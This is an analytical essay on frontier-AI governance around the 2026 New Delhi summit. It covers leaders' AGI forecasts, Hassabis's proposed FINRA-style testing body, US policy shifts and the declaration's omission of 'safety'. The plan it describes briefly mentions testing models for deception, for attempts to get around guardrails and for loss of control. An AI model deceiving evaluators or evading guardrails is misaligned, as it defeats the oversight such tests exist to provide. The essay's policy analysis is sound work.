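The heads of the three leading American AI companies all expected enormous changes within a few years, but they were forecasting different things.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, 18 February | AGI | In five to eight years |
| Hassabis, 19 February | AGI | "Maybe within the next five years" |
| Altman, 19 February | Early versions of superintelligence | Possibly in a couple of years |
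| Altman, 19 February | More of the world's intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | Possibly by the end of 2028 |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 19 February | AI that surpasses human cognitive ability in most areas | Within a few years |

Hassabis had probably become somewhat more confident that AGI was near, but the evidence that he had halved his timetable is weak. Perrigo wrote that he appeared to have done so, because Hassabis now said five years and had said five to ten a year earlier. However, IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) reports that he had said five to eight years just the day before, so the difference may be a change of phrasing between two speeches. The "maybe" in his keynote also leaves room for a later date. By July he was writing that AGI was "probably only a few short years away".

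Hassabis also uses a demanding definition of AGI, describing it in his July essay as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. Amodei's forecast, summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), covers only most areas. It could therefore come true several years before AGI as Hassabis defines it, even if the two agree about the pace of progress.

Altman's claim about data centres is the hardest to check. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he admitted the statement was extraordinary and could be wrong, but he gave no way to measure "intellectual capacity". A very large number of copies of an ordinary model might be enough if the term means the total amount of thinking done, but the number of copies matters much less if it means the ability to solve the hardest problems.

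Hassabis also described AGI as having ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Taken literally, that means a hundred times as much change per year. He offered this as a rough illustration of the scale, not a calculation, but it helps explain why he thinks existing institutions may be too weak.

### What did he mean by "smart regulation"?

In February 2025 Hassabis said that cooperation on AI "has to be international" and should include governments, companies, academics and civil society, but Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) noted that he had no specific plan for achieving this. In Delhi he also called for minimum standards. By June 2026 he was warning of a "race to the bottom" among the leading companies and saying that regulation had to be "fleet-footed" enough to keep up, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

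He finally set out a plan on 14 July. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by the industry, that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. The AI version would work roughly like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold counts as a frontier model, whether it is open or closed and whichever country it comes from.
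2. The developer shares the model up to 30 days before release. This is voluntary at first.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around guardrails. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. Once the tests have proved effective and robust, frontier models must pass them before anyone can deploy them in the United States.
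5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.

The body would update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter to begin with. It would design them with the companies at first, but later write its own secret tests. Companies with frontier models would also be encouraged to publish technical details, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research.

This proposal is serious and much more specific than anything Hassabis said in Delhi. It gives "smart" a fairly clear meaning: technical tests that change often, apply only to the most capable models and become compulsory after a trial period.

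### How much could the body test in 30 days?

If each test of an AI agent takes ten hours, one copy of the model running continuously can complete 72 tests in 30 days (720 hours). The body would need about 42 copies to complete 3,000 tests in that time. If the model passed them all, the body could conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%.

To lower that limit to about 0.0001%, the body would need three million tests and roughly 42,000 copies. Hassabis is therefore right that it would need substantial funding for computing power as well as staff. The calculation assumes that every test is ready on the first day and that reading the results takes no time, so the real number of copies would be higher.

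A month is enough to find many serious problems, but the body would have to focus on a few dangers. It would also struggle to repeat the tests if the developer changed the model in the third week. Hassabis does not say whether a changed model would get another 30 days.

### What the plan leaves open

Hassabis leaves open the decisions that companies and governments would dispute most. He does not say how badly a model would have to perform to fail, or whether a developer could appeal. He says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies "if deemed necessary", but does not say who would decide, on what evidence or for how long.

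The moving threshold could also exempt dangerous models. Suppose a model counts as frontier this year if it scores 80 on the benchmarks, and progress pushes the threshold up to 95 within two years. A start-up then releases a model that scores 85. It may be more capable than every model the body tested in the first year, but it is exempt because it scores below 95. If one of those earlier models could help somebody make a pathogen, the new one may be able to do so too. The body could solve this by keeping a separate, fixed threshold for dangerous abilities.

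Hassabis also warns in the essay about systems that improve themselves, which a company could run internally for months before it had anything to release. His plan encourages good internal security but gives the body no clear right to inspect such a system.

Open models are a harder problem. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber abilities and pose much graver biological and nuclear threats. The American market is large enough to make most companies take a test seriously, but a foreign developer that gives its model away may not care about access to that market.

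### Is a leader of the race asking others to slow down?

Google DeepMind is one of the companies setting the pace that worries Hassabis. A week before he published his plan, Axios reported that it was among the companies that had weakened their promises to pause near dangerous thresholds. A sceptic can reasonably ask why he wants new rules for everyone when his company has loosened its own.

Hassabis points to competition, writing that companies are "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and that progress is outpacing people's understanding of the technology. A rule that binds every company would let DeepMind stop without losing customers and researchers to rivals.

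This is a good argument for compulsory rules, but it doesn't justify doing less voluntarily. Competition makes it much harder for a company to stop training for a year than to keep a published promise about testing, admit outside evaluators or report failures. The argument also weakens the case for the first stage of his plan, since a company under pressure to release a model could decline to share it.

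The rules could also protect the leading companies, which would pay for most of the standards body and help design its first tests. Hassabis reduces this risk by exempting start-ups and academics whose models are not at the frontier, and by inviting open-source representatives onto the board. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wants a majority of the board to be independent. In the essay, Hassabis promises only that the board would include independent experts, which is a weaker safeguard.

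Amodei instead proposed a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. The proposals differ mainly in who would hold the authority. A government agency would depend less on the industry's money, but it might struggle to hire people whom AI companies pay extremely well. Hassabis's body could pay more and probably start sooner, but it would depend on the companies it judged. On balance, the power to block a release seems safer with a public agency, which could still buy technical help from a body like his.

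After months of private briefings, Hassabis said that other company heads agreed with him at a high level. This is his own account, but their public statements are consistent with it. Amodei already wanted binding rules, and in September both he and Altman called for pacing frontier AI development.

### Altman's atomic agency

In his Delhi keynote, Altman said the world "may need something like the IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency) to coordinate AI internationally. He particularly wanted it to be able to respond quickly when circumstances changed.

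Altman gave no details of the agency's powers, members or budget, and the comparison with the IAEA is weakest on speed. IAEA inspectors work under agreements with individual countries, which can take years to negotiate, and a government can restrict their access. They also count physical material. An AI agency could count chips in much the same way, but a dangerous model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes. Altman's agency would need to be much faster than the IAEA, and governments would have to give it permission in advance to act in an emergency.

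The rest of Altman's speech is slightly at odds with the idea. He argued that concentrating AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin", and that societies should accept some failures to avoid permanent totalitarian control. He also favoured releasing each new level of AI so that society could get used to it. Accepting failures makes sense when each one is small, but he also warned that open biological models could help people create new pathogens, and one such failure might kill millions. He proposed a "society-wide approach" to defence, which is sensible but would have to be in place before the models are released.

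Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) reports that Altman had supported global oversight, then warned in 2025 that too tight an approach could hold America back in the AI race. In Delhi he said regulation was needed "urgently". He and Hassabis agreed on the urgency and on some kind of international coordination, but neither asked governments at the summit to adopt a particular rule.

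### Why Washington said no

On 20 February, the day the BBC reported Hassabis's interview, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

He made three main arguments. The first was that centralised control would slow the adoption of AI and could become a tool of tyranny. The second was that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The third was that governance has to be local because people in different countries have different needs. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought the world had neglected for decades out of fear. Altman had cited nuclear power the day before as an example of successful oversight.

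Hassabis's exemption for smaller developers partly addresses the point about established companies. The case for local rules is strong for schools, hospitals and courts, but weak for frontier risk. If a model released in California helps somebody in Europe make a pathogen, people in India may die of it, and no Indian rule could have prevented the release.

Kratsios said that rules to protect the public were necessary to earn its trust, and he preferred rules for particular uses and sectors. He also announced an initiative on industry-led standards for secure AI agents, which is fairly close to the "minimum standards" Hassabis wanted, at least for agents. But rules for particular sectors would not work well for a general-purpose model whose most dangerous use falls outside any sector.

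The administration had already distanced itself from the scientific side of the summit process. In early February, Yoshua Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, though it had backed the previous edition. Britain, China and the European Union supported the 2026 report.

The US refusal to support the report by Bengio and colleagues is harder to justify than the refusal in Delhi, because the report makes no policy recommendations. The United States could have supported it and still rejected every proposal for global governance. The lack of US support made it easier for other governments to treat the report as one side's opinion, although it did not change the evidence.

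### How the American position changed

The administration soon dropped its hands-off approach at home. In June 2026 it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Axios reports that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly in early July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

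The order contradicted Kratsios's promise of regulatory certainty, because companies could not know in advance what would get a model blocked. It was consistent with what he had said about global governance, since Washington was acting alone. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" and used it to argue for a permanent system. He said the signals from the administration about his plan were "very positive", and he wanted the new body running before the end of the year.

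His plan also suits American politics better than his 2025 position that cooperation must be international. He now wanted the United States to build the system first and hoped other countries would base shared standards on it. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book about DeepMind, similarly thinks Europe will have to follow America's lead, according to Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026). Starting in Washington is practical because most frontier companies are under its authority. But other countries would then receive a standard they had little part in writing, which is what many people in Delhi had complained about.

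International talks continued without producing a common system. That summer, the G7 invited the heads of frontier companies to meet its leaders in France, and all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that Kratsios had criticised in Delhi for its "atmosphere of fear". China was promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* treats these meetings as evidence that the US and China were moving further apart.

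By autumn, however, the US and China were talking directly about AI incidents, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed them in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reported that Trump said they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

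This was a real change from February, when the American delegation discussed AI risk mainly as an excuse for bureaucracy. Washington could still say it rejected global governance, because a deal between two governments creates no global authority. Such a deal would also include both governments whose companies matter most. But without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell what either side promised, and an inspector would have no written terms to check.

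Hassabis returned to international cooperation on AI on 1 December, when he shared a post on X about Andy Burnham's call for human control of AI. He wrote that regulation and governance were very important, according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). His support may help Burnham win over other company leaders, but it was easy to give, because Burnham's proposed compact does not yet have terms that would burden Google.

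## How much frontier-risk content survived in the official programme?

Very little frontier-risk content survived in the official programme. Governments endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier", and the official working group on safety produced resources and advice for countries that are adopting AI. Frontier risk came up at Bharat Mandapam mainly in company leaders' speeches and in sessions that outside bodies organised.

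IndiaAI's original brief for the working group did not mention weapons or loss of control, so negotiators had little frontier-risk content to cut. The brief did include the word "safety", but it was gone by the time the summit opened.

### What governments endorsed

The New Delhi Declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published in full, has a preamble, a short chapter on each of the seven themes, and a conclusion. In most chapters, governments explain why a subject matters and then "recognize" or "take note of" a voluntary outcome of the summit process. These outcomes include a charter on wider access to AI in the chapter on resources, a network of research institutions in the chapter on science, and a set of principles for retraining workers in the chapter on skills.

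The safety chapter, "Secure and Trusted AI", is three sentences and about 100 words long, and nothing in it commits governments to test models, report incidents or restrict anything. Governments call secure, trustworthy and robust AI a foundation for public trust and economic benefit. They recognise the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that allow innovation while promoting the public interest. They also recognise a guidance note and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of resources.

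The ministry lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. Some sources give lower totals because the list grew. News On AIR reported 88 on 21 February, and *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a copy of the text from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 89, without Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. Singh and colleagues, of Carnegie India, give 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which counts the two organisations twice.

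Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba. Governments this hostile to each other could all sign partly because signing required nothing of them. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that the breadth was deliberate and that the declaration creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

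### Counting the words

CEPA also correctly says that the declaration never uses "risk" or "safety". The counts below include headings but not the list of endorsers.

| Word in the New Delhi Declaration | Times used |
|---|---|
| risk | 0 |
| safe, safety | 0 |
| frontier | 0 |
| secure, security | 4 |
| trust, trusted, trustworthy, trustworthiness | 5 |
| voluntary | 10 |

Singh and colleagues compared references to "AI safety" in the main texts of all four summits:

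| Summit | References to "AI safety" | Endorsers | Did the United States sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD | Yes |

These figures are only a rough guide, because Singh and colleagues do not explain whether they counted the exact phrase or every use of "safety", and the texts differ in length. The pattern is still clear enough to test CEPA's account of a gradual shift in which Seoul had already moved beyond frontier companies. The main break came in Paris, where the count fell by more than half after barely changing in Seoul.

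The New Delhi text contains nothing like the Bletchley text's passage on what AI developers should do about safety. In the Bletchley text, published by the UK government, governments said that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. They named safety testing and evaluations as ways to meet it, and encouraged developers to be open about how they would prevent misuse and problems of control.

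Signatories in Paris wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other things, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. The nearest phrase in the New Delhi text is "secure, trustworthy and robust", which omits "safe".

The size of the group is probably part of the explanation, since 90 countries will agree on less than ten would. But the United States, China and India were all among the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so a text on severe risk doesn't have to exclude the major powers. Washington's position had changed a great deal by the New Delhi summit.

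### From "safe" to "secure"

Security usually means protecting an AI system from attackers, while safety means protecting people from harm that the system causes. A model whose weights nobody can steal is still unsafe if a paying customer can use it to learn how to grow a pathogen.

Some governments use "security" more broadly. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the institute still tests for severe risks. Singh and colleagues accordingly credit India with broadening the discussion to security, and the declaration's phrase "potential security aspects" could cover the use of AI to make weapons. But the governments did not define the phrase, and it fits loss of control poorly, because that can happen without an attacker. The governments also committed to less than CEPA's summary implies. CEPA quotes them as holding that these aspects "remain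 important", but in the full sentence they call only "deepening our understanding" of these aspects important.

The wording changed before the summit. On 11 December 2025, the Safe and Trusted AI Working Group held an official event at IIT Madras about what it then called an "AI Safety Commons", according to the programme in CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025). EU governments had a revised draft of the declaration by 10 February. That draft, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already has the chapter title "Secure and Trusted AI" and the library name "Trusted AI Commons".

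The final declaration differs from the draft only in corrections to spelling, grammar and punctuation, so governments had settled the wording at least eight days before AI Safety Connect's main day and ten days before its ministerial panel. The speeches in Delhi had almost no chance of changing the declaration, though they may have influenced what ministers did afterwards.

The word "safety" was most likely left out of the declaration because India wanted signatures from the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris. Both had dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes by June 2025. Singh and colleagues write that India did not push to include safety in the declaration. This evidence is circumstantial, but the explanation fits India's behaviour later in the year, when there was no joint text to negotiate. In July, the junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan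 Singh, told a UN meeting in Geneva that India was committed to AI that is "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive", according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

If India did trade the word for signatures, the benefit was that the United States stayed in the summit series, which matters to anyone who wants the forum to exist in an emergency. But it was a poor trade for addressing frontier risk, because the text the United States signed contains no requests or requirements for American companies.

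### The Trusted AI Commons

The working group's main product is a plan for the Trusted AI Commons, an online library of resources for testing AI and making it more trustworthy. The similarly named Global AI Impact Commons is a collection of successful AI projects that other countries can copy. A government could use the Impact Commons to find an AI system for its schools, then use the Trusted AI Commons to test that system before buying it. *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) discusses both as part of India's technology diplomacy.

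*India AI Summit*, by the Centre for Public Policy Research (CPPR) in Kochi, India, describes the plan in detail. The library would hold benchmarks, evaluation and auditing tools, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming. It would be open to everyone but designed especially for countries with few resources. India would host a small secretariat, an informal steering group would meet twice a year, and volunteers would contribute the material. Countries could adapt any of the material but would not have to use it.

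Suppose Tanzania's health ministry wants to buy a chatbot that advises pregnant women in Swahili. It could take 500 medical questions from the Commons, have local midwives correct them, and put them to two competing products. If one gets 40 wrong and the other 90, the ministry has a good reason to prefer the first, and can ask its developer to fix the 40 errors before any patient uses it. Without the Commons, the ministry might have to write all 500 questions itself or rely on the seller's word.

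The same test would not show whether the underlying model could help somebody make a weapon. The ministry would need specialists and access to a version without guardrails to test that. The most sensitive questions also do not belong in an open library, because they have to stay secret from both developers and attackers. The red-teaming frameworks could still help a new safety institute train its staff, but CPPR does not mention weapons or loss of control in its description.

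The Commons' more immediate problem is funding. Balaraman Ravindran, the working group's chair, said in his June interview that it had not received enough money to develop anything itself. According to the transcript he and Singh published, the Commons would start by collecting other people's work and making it easier to find. He hoped that once governments saw how useful it was, they would pay for research to fill the gaps.

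The Commons had not launched by then. Ravindran said his colleagues had begun gathering material and would announce it soon. The OECD, Mozilla, Mistral, the UK AI Security Institute and others had asked developers to submit open-source tools by 31 March, partly to help shape the "upcoming" Commons. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of the summit's results, includes a framework for the Commons but no working library.

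Ravindran also said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea. A free library of tests places no duty on them, so they had little reason to object. No companies were members of the working group, but they were not excluded from its discussions. The provisional programme for the December event included speakers from Microsoft, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, and two closed-door roundtables of about 20 people each.

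Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* calls the working group's approach necessary but too narrow, arguing that wider access to technical tools is not enough without social, legal and institutional reform. In the Tanzanian example, the ministry would also need somebody with the authority to reject the worse chatbot, and patients would need somewhere to complain.

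### The guidance note

The other product is a high-level note on AI governance. Ravindran describes it as a list of issues that any national AI policy should address, rather than a model law for countries to copy. Besides regulation, it covers what he calls "enablement", such as training people and providing computing power. The first draft borrowed from India's AI guidelines, which he also helped write. Those guidelines include self-regulation, voluntary commitments and incident reporting, and he said parts of that system carried over into the note.

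Incident reporting is the part of the note most relevant to frontier risk, but Ravindran does not mention weapons or loss of control in his account. He also said that a document like this had not really been produced before, which exaggerates its novelty, since the OECD's AI principles already include recommendations for national policy. The extent of the Global South's contribution may be new.

Sources disagree about who endorsed which document. Carnegie India says that 22 countries endorsed the guidance note. CPPR says that 22 countries and UNICEF endorsed the framework for the Commons. It names Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the UK among them, and says the United States did not endorse it. The declaration treats the note as part of the Commons, so governments may have endorsed the two together.

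Ravindran said that almost none of the supporters would have signed a more prescriptive note. He is probably right, but even this light text attracted fewer than a quarter as many countries as the declaration did. That suggests there was little agreement on anything more specific than the declaration's three sentences.

### How many sessions were about frontier risk?

A reasonable rule is to count a session only if its main subject was severe misuse of frontier AI or loss of control over it. This would exclude a panel on biased hiring software or a general speech that mentions danger in passing. The table applies the rule to nine sessions with some connection to safety or governance.

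| Session | Main subject | Frontier risk? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Connect's ministerial panel | International coordination on frontier safety | Yes |
| Ada Lovelace Institute panel | Enforcing red lines | Yes |
| "AI Safety at the Global Level" | Getting scientific evidence into law | Borderline |
| Globethics roundtable | Turning safety principles into policy | No |
| Digital Empowerment Foundation panel | People excluded from public services | No |
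| "Building the Next Wave of AI" | Benchmarks based on real use | No |
| "Towards a Safer South" | A research network for the Global South | No |
| "Driving Social Good with AI" | Evaluation and open-source software | No |
| Leaders' Plenary, morning session | Fair access to AI | No |

Two of these nine sessions clearly count as frontier-risk content, and a third might. Outside bodies organised both of the clear cases, so neither belongs to the official programme in the strict sense. Two is a minimum, since the ministry expected around 500 sessions in all, but these nine were much more likely than most to discuss frontier risk. Even ten times as many would be only 20 sessions, or about 4% of the total.

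Several of the others were about safety, but mostly about everyday failures rather than frontier risks. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports that Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission backed the network because developers test most models in English, while India has 22 official languages. In Digital Watch's *Driving Social Good with AI*, panellists recommended red-teaming in which people who know a subject well look for ways a model might fail them. This work is valuable and uses some of the same methods as frontier testing.

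On the main stage, frontier risk came up mainly in the keynotes of Sam Altman and other company heads, who warned governments about systems their own companies were building. Speakers at the morning session of the plenary instead discussed access, responsible governance and benefits for the Global South, according to Digital Watch's summary.

The declaration doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report, the obvious independent source, even though India's IT minister had written a foreword to it. None of the main official events, from the opening ceremony to the CEO Roundtable, was devoted to it. BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* reports that the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, missed the main stage because he was stuck for 45 minutes in traffic caused by VIP motorcades. He gave his remarks over a blurry video link from the Canadian embassy instead. He was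 evidently due to speak, so his absence from the stage is better evidence of bad traffic planning than of the hosts' priorities.

### Who said the risks stayed "in the corridors"?

BOOM, an Indian news outlet, also printed the week's best-known complaint. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a backer of AI Safety Connect, said many risks were "discussed in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but were missing from the official outcome. BOOM does not report when or where he said this.

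Brakel named three kinds of risk: child safety, national security and loss of control. He is right that the declaration addresses none of them directly. But IndiaAI's list of outcomes includes an item called "AI and Child Safety", so his complaint is too broad if "official outcome" means everything the summit produced. None of the 12 items on that list mentions loss of control or weapons in its title, and the only title containing the word "frontier" is that of the companies' pledge on usage statistics and languages.

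Saying that the discussion took place in the "corridors" is also a slight understatement. The hosts gave AI Safety Connect's ministerial panel a room at the summit venue, but kept the discussion there separate from the negotiations.

### Was safety sidelined?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes a continued official shift away from frontier AI. It contrasts company leaders' forecasts that AGI was only years away with a declaration that largely repeated aspirational language from earlier UN resolutions. CEPA goes further, arguing that governments now treat AI as an economic asset to win and that the summit series revolves around growth and competition. The summit texts support both accounts on frontier risk.

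Ravindran rejects this account and blames the press for it. He estimated that more than 60% of the summit's events and discussions were about "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". The written summary of the interview changes this to safety, trust and cross-border collaboration, and omitting access makes the figure sound much more like a measure of safety.

Even in his own words, the 60% estimate doesn't establish how much of the programme was about frontier risk, because his category combines safety with access and collaboration. In a programme of 500 sessions, 300 would fall into that category, and safety could account for 20 of them (4% of the programme) or 200 (40%). The estimate also doesn't show how many of the safety sessions dealt with frontier risk.

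His argument about priorities is much better. He said existential risk is a fine topic for people who don't depend on AI for basic services. In poorer countries, AI could improve health care, education and government offices for hundreds of millions of people. He wanted to encourage that first and work out the guardrails during deployment.

If a summit opens with the danger of human extinction, a health minister whose rural districts have hardly any doctors may hear rich countries advising her to wait for something they already have. She can't do much about the danger, since she has no frontier company to regulate and no access to unreleased models. But she can find out whether a medical chatbot gives bad advice in her country's languages, and nobody else is likely to do it for her. If the summit helps her do that, she has a reason to come back, and her staff learn skills they would need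 for worse risks.

Ravindran weakened this case by putting a number on the risk. He said it would be wrong to begin by telling people about a "0.0001 percent existential risk from AI", which is one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths among about eight billion people. Tuberculosis kills far more people than that in India every year, so on his figure a useful medical chatbot would easily be the higher priority. If the risk were 1%, there would be 80 million expected deaths, and the priorities would look very different.

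Ravindran gave no source for the number and probably didn't mean it literally. But much of the disagreement depends on it, because people who want frontier risk on the agenda generally think the danger is thousands of times greater. There is good reason not to be confident in such a small number, because he said in the same interview that many recent developments in AI, such as models that find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own, had been "black swan events" that nobody anticipated.

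His case has a more basic gap. He showed why a summit in the Global South shouldn't *open* with existential risk, but not why the declaration left out severe risk altogether. Governments could have kept all seven themes in the same order and added one sentence on testing the most capable models. The health minister would have lost nothing by this, and she might even have wanted it, because a country with few doctors would suffer badly in an engineered pandemic.

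Ravindran also argued that risks other people neglect, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, deserve attention now. He said there are enough researchers to study these without waiting for an answer on existential risk. That is sensible, and existential risk research need not wait for answers on these other risks either. The summit had room for both, with around 500 sessions and seven working groups.

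It is harder to judge how much the omission matters. IAPS concedes that the much stronger Seoul commitments have had limited practical effect, so a paragraph on frontier risk in New Delhi might have changed nothing. But Singh and colleagues credit Bletchley with prompting several governments to set up safety institutes, and the British one was still finding serious problems in frontier models in 2026. A summit text has no force of its own, but it can give officials a reason to ask for staff and money. The New Delhi declaration could support a request for help testing a medical chatbot, but it does not mention testing for loss of control.
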